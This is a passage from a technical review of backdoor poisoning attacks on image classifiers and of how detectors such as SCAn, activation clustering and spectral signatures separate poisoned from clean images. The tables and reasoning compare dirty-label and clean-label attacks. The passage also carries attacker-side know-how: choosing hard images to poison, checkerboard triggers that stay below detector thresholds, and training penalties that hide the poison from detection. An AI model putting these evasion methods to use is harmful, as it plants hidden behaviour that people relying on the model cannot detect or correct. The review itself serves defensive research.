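| SCAn | 46.1% | 2.6% | 86.2% | 2.0% |
| Cosine method | 1.3% | 4.9% | 100.0% | 6.2% |

In the last feature layer, the cosine method flagged triggered images less often than clean ones. Triggered images were evidently less likely than genuine traffic signs to lie at an unusual angle to the target average, similar to what Granziol found with distances on CIFAR-10. But SCAn still detected nearly half of the triggered images, so some difference between them and the clean images remained.

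On CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 often remained informative. The next table shows how many triggered images the cosine method detected using one layer at a time. The method wrongly flagged at most 2.3% of clean images in each test. Layer 9 is the last hidden layer, and layer 10 contains the class scores.

| Layer | Image warping | Visible pattern, different for each image |
|---|---|---|
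| 5 | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.4% |

The measured difference between the two attacks is much larger at layer 9 than at layer 8. The near-zero rates at layer 10 are expected because a successful attack gives triggered images high scores for the target class.

The detection tests used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 for GTSRB, so the network may account for much of the contrast between the two datasets. When Yuan and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on GTSRB with a patch trigger, SCAn detected 94.6% of the poisoned images, about twice its rate with MobileNetV2. However, the poisoning rates also differed (10% and 5%), and Yuan and colleagues tested training images instead of new ones.

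The similarities measured by Jebreel and colleagues combine the effects of source residue, the trigger component and missing target features without separating them. In a middle layer, the activation vector for a stop sign with a sticker would point away from the average vector for speed limit signs even if the network had not yet responded to the sticker. A curve for clean source images would help to show how much of the gap exists without the trigger and at which layer the trigger begins to change it. These similarities would not reflect a difference in the length of the activation vectors alone.

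An attacker who controls training can also shrink the gap directly. The full paper describes an attack on CIFAR-10 that adds a training penalty on the angle between triggered images and the clean target average at each layer. With a strong penalty, the attack success rate stayed at about 97%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.5% to 90.3%. SCAn's detection rate fell from 96.6% to zero, and activation clustering's fell from 99.5% to 26.2%. The trigger type and source content were the same with and without the penalty, so neither determines the size of the gap on its own. The penalty could have reduced source residue, the trigger component or both.

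### Separation by gradient

Yuan and colleagues assume that a backdoored network maps poisoned images and clean images with the target label to similar areas of its activation space. They cite Huang and colleagues for this, although Huang and colleagues' own plot showed poisoned images in a separate cluster after ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues reason that the two groups of images start out very different, so the network must move them towards the target label in different directions.

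The method computes how much the score for an image's assigned label would change if each activation in a layer increased slightly. These rates of change form the *activation gradient*. The method then measures the angle between each image's gradient and that of a clean reference image with the same label. For a label that includes poisoned images, the angles tend to form two groups.

Gradients cannot separate poisoned from clean images in the penultimate layer. The score for label k there is wₖ · h + bₖ, so its gradient with respect to h is wₖ for every image with that label, poisoned or clean, however far apart their activations are. In earlier layers, the gradient can vary because different images activate different neurons later in the network. Yuan and colleagues found the strongest signs of separation in the later intermediate layers, roughly where Jebreel and colleagues found the widest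 gap in activations.

They also compared silhouette scores for activations and gradients, using the highest score from any convolutional layer. With the patch trigger, activations scored 0.53 and gradients 0.66. Gradients scored higher in all eight attacks, though in one case the difference was only 0.466 to 0.457. The lowest activation score, 0.38, came from the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues, for which gradients scored 0.52. The activations were therefore fairly well separated in at least one layer, which qualifies the premise. However, these scores don't show how well they were separated in the last hidden layer.

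A difference in gradients supports the idea that poisoned and clean images reach the same label through different neurons. It does not show whether those neurons respond to the trigger or to source features, so this evidence too concerns the combined effect of the two.

One of the paper's tests shows that a mismatch between an image's content and its label can by itself change the gradient's direction considerably. Yuan and colleagues took a data set poisoned with blended triggers and added up to 1,000 clean images from other classes, labelled as the target. Some of these images had gradients at large angles to the clean reference. With 100 or 1,000 added images, the method picked them out as the most distant in its early rounds and reached the poisoned ones later. However, the network may process triggered images differently from mislabelled images that it has to memorise.

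In another test, Yuan and colleagues added noise to poisoned images and restored their original labels. The gradients of these images were almost identical to those of clean images with the same labels, which they attributed to the class information remaining in the images. But the noise may have weakened the trigger, and the gradients measured changes in the true class's score instead of the target's. The result therefore doesn't show how much source information remains when a trigger succeeds.

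## How clean-label poisoning changes the answer

Most of the gaps described so far come from dirty-label poison, whose content comes from a class other than its label. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training images need not contain features of another class, but the images the attacker later uses to trigger the backdoor still do.

### Training poisons and triggered test inputs

In a dirty-label attack, the training poisons and the triggered test inputs are the same kind of image, such as stop signs with stickers. In a clean-label attack, the training poisons are speed limit signs with stickers, while the test inputs are still stop signs with stickers. In the notation for the averages of the four groups of images, their gaps from clean target images are

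gap for training poisons = m(t,τ) − m(t)

gap for triggered test inputs = m(s,τ) − m(t)

If the attacker adds only a trigger, the training gap is just the trigger's effect on target images, while the test gap also includes the difference in content. Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine training data, so in a clean-label attack they respond only to the training gap.

With correct labels, the network also has less need to learn the trigger, because it can classify a speed limit sign with a sticker by the sign's content alone. In the invented stop sign network, the average speed limit sign scores 5.5 for "speed limit" and 0 for "stop" even if the sticker activation is zero. But the sticker makes the network classify a stop sign with stop features of 4 as a speed limit sign only if the sticker activation exceeds 2, because that activation counts double in the speed limit score.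 When an attack with a plain trigger works, the network has learned a stronger response to the trigger than it needed to fit the poisoned images.

The trigger may also be stronger at test time than in training. Turner and colleagues trained networks with a faint version of their pattern, which changed pixel values by 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Whenever the faint pattern worked on more than 20% of test images, the fully visible pattern worked on nearly all of them. The activations of training poisons can therefore understate the trigger component in the inputs an attacker uses at test time. They also don't show how much source residue those inputs have.

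### Why correct labels make a trigger hard to learn

Networks learn most from images they classify badly. With the standard training loss, each image pushes up the score of its own label in proportion to

1 − p

where p is the probability that the network already gives that label. If the content of a speed limit sign is enough for a probability of 99%, the push is only 0.01. A relabelled stop sign whose content gives the label a probability of 1% produces a push of 0.99, which is 99 times as large.

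*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference between the two kinds of attack by comparing the poisons' features with those of the target class. Dirty-label poisons have features unlike those of the target class, so the network cannot fit them by their content and relies on the trigger instead. Clean-label poisons chosen at random share most of their features with the rest of the class. An attacker who keeps the labels correct should therefore do better by poisoning unusual members of the class.

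To test this, they ranked the images of one CIFAR-10 class by how difficult they were for a classifier and put a sinusoidal trigger, a faint wave pattern over the whole image, on a tenth of the class. The harder the chosen images were, the more often the attack succeeded. They then found a way to choose hard images without access to the other classes. The attacker computes features for each image with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and picks the images whose features are farthest from those of their 50 nearest neighbours in the target class. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 networks with a tenth of the target class poisoned.

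| Data set | Trigger | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 45.0% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended pattern | 37.6% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinusoidal | 60.5% | 85.4% |
| GTSRB | Patch | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| GTSRB | Blended pattern | 41.5% | 47.9% |
| GTSRB | Sinusoidal | 48.1% | 56.1% |

Choosing hard images to poison confounds a test of the trigger component, because these images lie far from the rest of their class in another network's features even without a trigger. If a backdoored network separates them from clean images, their unusual content could be the reason. Only random selection makes the content of poisoned and clean images the same on average.

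A trigger can also avoid the competition by resembling something the target class already has. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on face recognition that use real objects, such as sunglasses, as triggers. The simplest attack added correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. For four of five pairs of source and target people, the sunglasses never made the model mistake the source person for the target, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the target's images. For the fifth pair, the success rate was 81.5%.

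In that fifth pair, the sunglasses worked 26.2% of the time even without poison. Dao and colleagues attribute this to eyeglasses in some of the target person's ordinary photographs, and the success rate dropped sharply when they removed the training images that most resembled the trigger. As with the trigger made from pieces of a dog's face, part of the effect came from ordinary target-class content.

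Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, looked for a pattern that networks learn easily in spite of correct labels. Genuine features of the target class vary from image to image, whereas the trigger can be identical in every poisoned one. They therefore sought a pattern that stands out as much as possible from natural variation, and measured this by

separation = ½ α² δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where δ is the pattern, α its strength and Σ the covariance of the pixel values of clean images. A shift of 1 along a direction with a variance of 4 contributes 0.125 to the separation, while the same shift along a direction with a variance of 0.25 contributes 2. Neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar brightness. Under a simple model of this smoothness, the best pattern alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel, like a checkerboard.

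On CIFAR-10, this pattern succeeded on 95.7% of test images after the researchers added it to only 20 of the 5,000 images in the target class, changing no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. A network trained without poison assigned 5.2% of images with the fine checkerboard to the target class, so the poison accounts for nearly all of the effect. Under the same limits, a sinusoidal trigger succeeded on 0.4%, random noise on 0.6%, and a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide on 33.9%. All four attacks used the same number of correctly labelled images from the same class, so the pattern is the main difference between them.

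That separation is in pixels, and the paper's one plot of activations does not show the same separation. Yang and colleagues took activations from the last pooling layer of a ResNet-18, computed how strongly they varied together, and plotted the result with t-SNE. On CIFAR-10, the 20 poisoned images largely overlapped with clean images of the target class. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the 520 poisoned images, which made up 40% of the target class, occupied somewhat different regions from the clean images but did not form a clearly separate group. Beatrix, a detector that uses the same kind of features, scored the two target classes 1.30 and 0.53, far below its threshold of about 7.4.

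A trigger can thus control the label of most test images without producing an obvious cluster among the training poisons. This may be because the network responds less strongly to the pattern when target features are already present. The pattern may also move activations in a direction in which clean target images vary a lot. The CIFAR-10 plot also includes only 20 poisons, so it could easily fail to show a real difference.

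### Measured gaps for plain triggers

For sinusoidal triggers, Qi and colleagues plotted a CIFAR-10 network's activations with t-SNE, and the poisoned and clean images clearly separate. They needed to poison 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images, for the attack to work. If they kept the labels correct, as the original sinusoidal attack does, then a fifth of the target class's training images carried the trigger, and the separation cannot come from the poisoned images belonging to a different class. But they give no silhouette score for the plot, and t-SNE does not preserve the size of gaps between groups.

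Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, report detection results for a sinusoidal trigger on traffic signs, but the poisoned images were mislabelled. They use the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a detector that ranks every poisoned image above every clean one and 0.5 for guessing. Activation clustering scored 0.79 when 5% of the images with the target label were poisoned and 0.96 when 18.6% were. SCAn, which accounts for normal variation within a class, scored 0.86 and 0.93 at the same poisoning rates. These figures measure the combined effect of the trigger and the content from other classes.

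The same paper has a more useful comparison on MNIST, where Guo and colleagues used one 3×3 pixel pattern in both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. The activations are the 128 numbers that feed the network's final layer. The table gives the AUC at five poisoning rates, each a share of the images with the target label.

| Poisoned share | Activation clustering, dirty-label | Activation clustering, clean-label | SCAn, dirty-label | SCAn, clean-label |
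|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.528 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 0.610 | 0.997 | 0.988 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.746 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.979 |

The SCAn results are good evidence that a trigger can separate poisoned from clean images without features from another class. The clean-label poisons were ordinary digits of the target class except for nine pixels, and SCAn still ranked nearly all of them correctly.

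Activation clustering did worse on the clean-label poisons at every rate in the table, which suggests that their gap was smaller or less prominent. Source residue may explain the difference, but the trigger component may also have been larger in the dirty-label networks, because wrong labels force the network to respond to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh the true digit. The clean-label figures also cover only the three to five target digits, out of ten, for which the attack succeeded. The network learned the trigger best on those digits, so the typical clean-label gap may be smaller than the table suggests.

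Another detector in the comparison, cluster impurity, blurs the images in a cluster and checks whether the network changes their labels. With the 3×3 pattern, its average AUC was 0.964 for dirty-label poison and 0.488 for clean-label poison. Blurring weakens the trigger, so the network tends to assign a dirty-label digit to its true class. A clean-label digit keeps its label because the target class is already its true class.

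### Adding a cluster's features to clean images

Guo and colleagues' detector, CCA-UD, is meant to work whether or not the poisoned images are correctly labelled. It finds clusters among the images with one label and subtracts the average activations of clean images of that class from the average of each cluster. It then adds the difference to the activations of clean images from the other classes. If the model now assigns most of these images the label under inspection, the detector flags the cluster.

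The next table gives its average results when the researchers set it to wrongly flag about 5% of clean images. The ramp trigger makes an image gradually brighter from one side to the other.

| Data set | Trigger | Labels of the poison | Poisoned images flagged | Clean target images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3×3 pattern | Wrong | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST | Ramp | Wrong | 97.5% | 5.0% |
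| MNIST | 3×3 pattern | Correct | 96.6% | 5.0% |
| Traffic signs | Sinusoidal | Wrong | 96.5% | 5.8% |
| Clothing | Ramp | Correct | 100.0% | 5.3% |

The clothing result is partly due to a strong trigger, whose slope setting is more than six times that of the MNIST ramp. It also comes from an earlier layer than the other results, before three fully connected layers.

For a plain clean-label trigger, the difference that CCA-UD adds is the training gap, m(t,τ) − m(t), which contains only the trigger component. The results with correct labels therefore show that the trigger's average effect on target images is enough to convert images of other classes. For dirty-label poison, the difference is the whole gap G, which Guo and colleagues note also contains features of the original classes.

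Those extra features should hinder the test, as the invented stop sign network shows. If a speed limit sign with a sticker has activations (0, 5.5, 4), subtracting the average speed limit sign leaves (0, 0, 4). Adding this to a clean stop sign gives a score of 4 for "stop" and 8 for "speed limit". For stickered stop signs under extractor A, which keeps the stop-sign features, the difference is (4, −5.5, 4). CCA-UD sets negative activations to zero after the addition, so the clean stop sign becomes (8, 0, 4), and the two labels tie at 8. Under extractor B, which drops the stop-sign features, the sum is (4, 0, 4), and "speed limit" again scores higher.

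Source residue and missing target features should both make the target label less likely in this test. The test's success on dirty-label poison is therefore evidence that the trigger component is large enough to outweigh the content of clean images. It is weaker evidence that little source residue remained, because the poison came from all the other classes, so the residue of any one class would make up only a small part of a cluster's average.

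### Images made hard to classify

Turner and colleagues used two methods to make images hard to recognise. Blending images with a generative model tended to leave a blurry picture without clear features. They thought small pixel changes instead added features of an incorrect class, which may be visible or too subtle for a person to notice.

The pixel changes, especially large ones, produced the stronger attacks. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network can fit a blurry image with only a weak response to the trigger, and that this response then fails on a clear test image. They think that fitting an image with strong features of the wrong class requires a response that outweighs those features. Consistent with this explanation, adding a little random noise made the attack more effective, while heavy noise, which destroyed most of the image's features, made it ineffective.

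The network may therefore represent the altered image as partly belonging to another class, so this poison resembles dirty-label poison more than one would expect from its correct label. The foreign features can widen the gap in the same way as source residue, although they are not source residue in the strict sense.

The training loss provides evidence that the network relies on the trigger. This loss is high when the network gives an image's label a low probability. Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 automobile images and tracked their loss throughout training, with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that of clean images and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high until the end of training, although the network classified ordinary test images well.

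In an extreme case, with all 5,000 images of the target class poisoned, the network misclassified the entire class when the trigger was absent.

These results show that the network needed the trigger to label the altered images correctly, but not what happened to the foreign features. The network could have kept them in its activations and outweighed them, as extractor A does, or removed them when the trigger was present, as extractor B does, and the loss would look the same either way.

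### Silhouette scores by attack

Qi and colleagues measured the gap for this attack and several others under similar conditions. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images labelled as the target class. They computed the silhouette score from the known division into poisoned and clean images, so the score does not depend on a clustering algorithm finding the poison. The table gives averages over three runs and the share of poison that spectral signatures removed.

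| Attack | Labels of the poison | Silhouette score | Attack success rate | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Wrong | 0.474 | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Visible pattern, different for each image | Wrong | 0.436 | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| Label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues | Correct | 0.396 | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Faint pattern, different for each image | Wrong | 0.393 | 95.3% | 63.5% |
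| Source-specific patch | Wrong | 0.287 | 96.5% | 62.9% |
| Blended pattern | Wrong | 0.261 | 89.0% | 53.8% |
| Adaptive blended pattern | Wrong | 0.107 | 76.5% | 13.3% |
| Adaptive patches | Wrong | 0.086 | 97.5% | 10.0% |

About 97% of the images with the target label were clean, so the average score mostly reflects how far clean images are from poisoned ones, compared with their distance from each other. How tightly the poisoned images group together hardly affects it. If every clean image had the average score, a score of 0.396 would mean that each was 1.66 times as far from the poisoned images as from other clean images. The ratio is 1.90 for the BadNets patch and 1.35 for the blended pattern.

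The label-consistent attack produced a wider gap than blending did, even though only the blended poison included images from other classes. A fairly wide gap therefore does not require such images. But the score of 0.396 does not prove that the trigger alone is sufficient, because the pixel changes also gave the label-consistent images features of other classes. The gap could come from the trigger, these added features, or both.

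Training two more networks would help separate the causes, one on the altered images without a trigger and the other on unaltered target images with the trigger. The second is difficult with only 150 poisons, because Turner and colleagues found plain clean-label triggers ineffective with fewer than 300. A network that has barely learned the trigger can't be used to measure the gap that a well-learned trigger would produce.

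The difference between 0.474 for BadNets and 0.396 for the label-consistent attack does not measure source residue, because the attacks used different triggers and the trigger alone can change the score substantially. The BadNets patch and the blended pattern were both used with wrong labels and the same number of poisons, but they scored 0.474 and 0.261. The wider gap under BadNets probably reflects a stronger response to the patch, although the two triggers may also have left different amounts of source residue.

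The adaptive attacks reduced the gap further without removing images from other classes. Qi and colleagues used weaker and more varied triggers in training and added triggered images with their correct labels, which penalised a strong response to the trigger. For the blended pattern, the score fell from 0.261 to 0.107. The researchers still found some difference when they searched for the straight boundary that best divided poisoned images from clean ones.

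Detection rates are less stable than these scores. Activation clustering removed 33.3% of the poisons and SCAn removed 66.7% when there were 150 label-consistent poisons, but both removed all of them when there were 300.

### Poisons moved towards triggered source images

A third kind of clean-label attack puts source-class features into the poison on purpose. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, altered target images so that they still looked like the target class but had activations close to those of source images with a coloured patch. The patch never appeared in the training data. In their main experiments, they retrained only the final layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, to distinguish one source class from one target class.

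Over ten random pairs of classes, accuracy on source images with the patch fell from 98.7% in clean networks to 43.7% in poisoned ones. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. The feature extractor was frozen, so every image had the same activations in both networks, and the poison could only move the boundary between the classes. The gap between poisoned and clean target images therefore came from what the attacker put into the images, not from a trigger response that the feature extractor learned during poisoning.

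The activations of patched source images must have contained both source features and patch features. The patch hardly affected accuracy in the clean networks, so the activations still identified the images' class. But the poisoned networks classified many patched source images differently from unpatched ones, so the patch must have changed the activations enough for the new final layer to use the difference.

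Saha and colleagues then tried to find the poison with spectral signatures. Each target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the method flagged the 135 with the highest scores, or 15%. It flagged none of the poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two.

They attribute the failure to poor separation, which their two-dimensional plot also shows. But if the poisoned and clean images were thoroughly mixed, the method should have flagged about 15 poisons per pair by chance. It flagged none in eight pairs, which means the poisons lay unusually close to the average along the direction in which the activations varied most. They could still have been far from the clean images in another direction, so the result does not show that the two groups overlapped.

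The attack also succeeded less often when it had to cover many source classes. In a network with 20 classes, it succeeded on 69.3% of patched images when the poison imitated a single source class, but on only 30.7% when it had to work for all the other classes. Saha and colleagues explain that a small set of poisons cannot represent the varied activations of patched images from so many classes.

Dao and colleagues tested more directly whether hidden-trigger poisons contain source-class features. Their most effective method altered photographs of the target person so that training on them would change the network's weights much as training on photographs of the source person with the physical trigger, labelled as the target person, would. For the test, they removed every real photograph of the source person from the training set, relabelled the altered photographs as the source person and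 trained a new network.

The new network recognised 75% of the real photographs of the source person with at least 85% confidence, although it had never been trained on one. It assigned none of 200 photographs of unrelated people to the source person, so it had not learned to use that label for unfamiliar faces. The altered photographs must have contained features that also identify the source person.

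Like Chen and colleagues' exclusionary reclassification, this test measures what a new network can learn from the images, not what the backdoored network kept in its activations. Dao and colleagues also allowed pixel values to change by up to 32, at least twice the limit in their main experiments, and larger changes can add more source features to an image.

Spectral signatures worked much better on these poisons than on those of Saha and colleagues. The method flagged 97.3% of the poisons, along with 19.8% of clean images, and retraining without the flagged images reduced attack success from 99.7% to zero. The two studies differ in how they made the poison, what data they used and how much of the network they trained, so the difference in results has no single explanation. Source-like features in the poison evidently do not determine how well this detector works.

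The poisons also differed from one another. SPECTRE removed 73.0% of them and activation clustering 62.2%, but the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time after retraining. In a plot of the activations, only some poisons lay near triggered photographs of the source person. Dao and colleagues conclude that a small subset of the poisons accounts for most of the attack's effect. An average over all the poisons could hide that subset's distinctive features.

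Their experiments also compared test photographs of the source person with and without the trigger. In a clean network the two sets overlapped, but in the backdoored network the photographs with the trigger had moved towards the target class. In two attacks, the trigger caused the network to mistake the source person for the target 98.7% and 97.5% of the time, but other people only 12.5% and 13.9% of the time. The activations feeding the final layer must therefore still have depended on who was wearing the trigger, even though every poisoned training image showed the target person.
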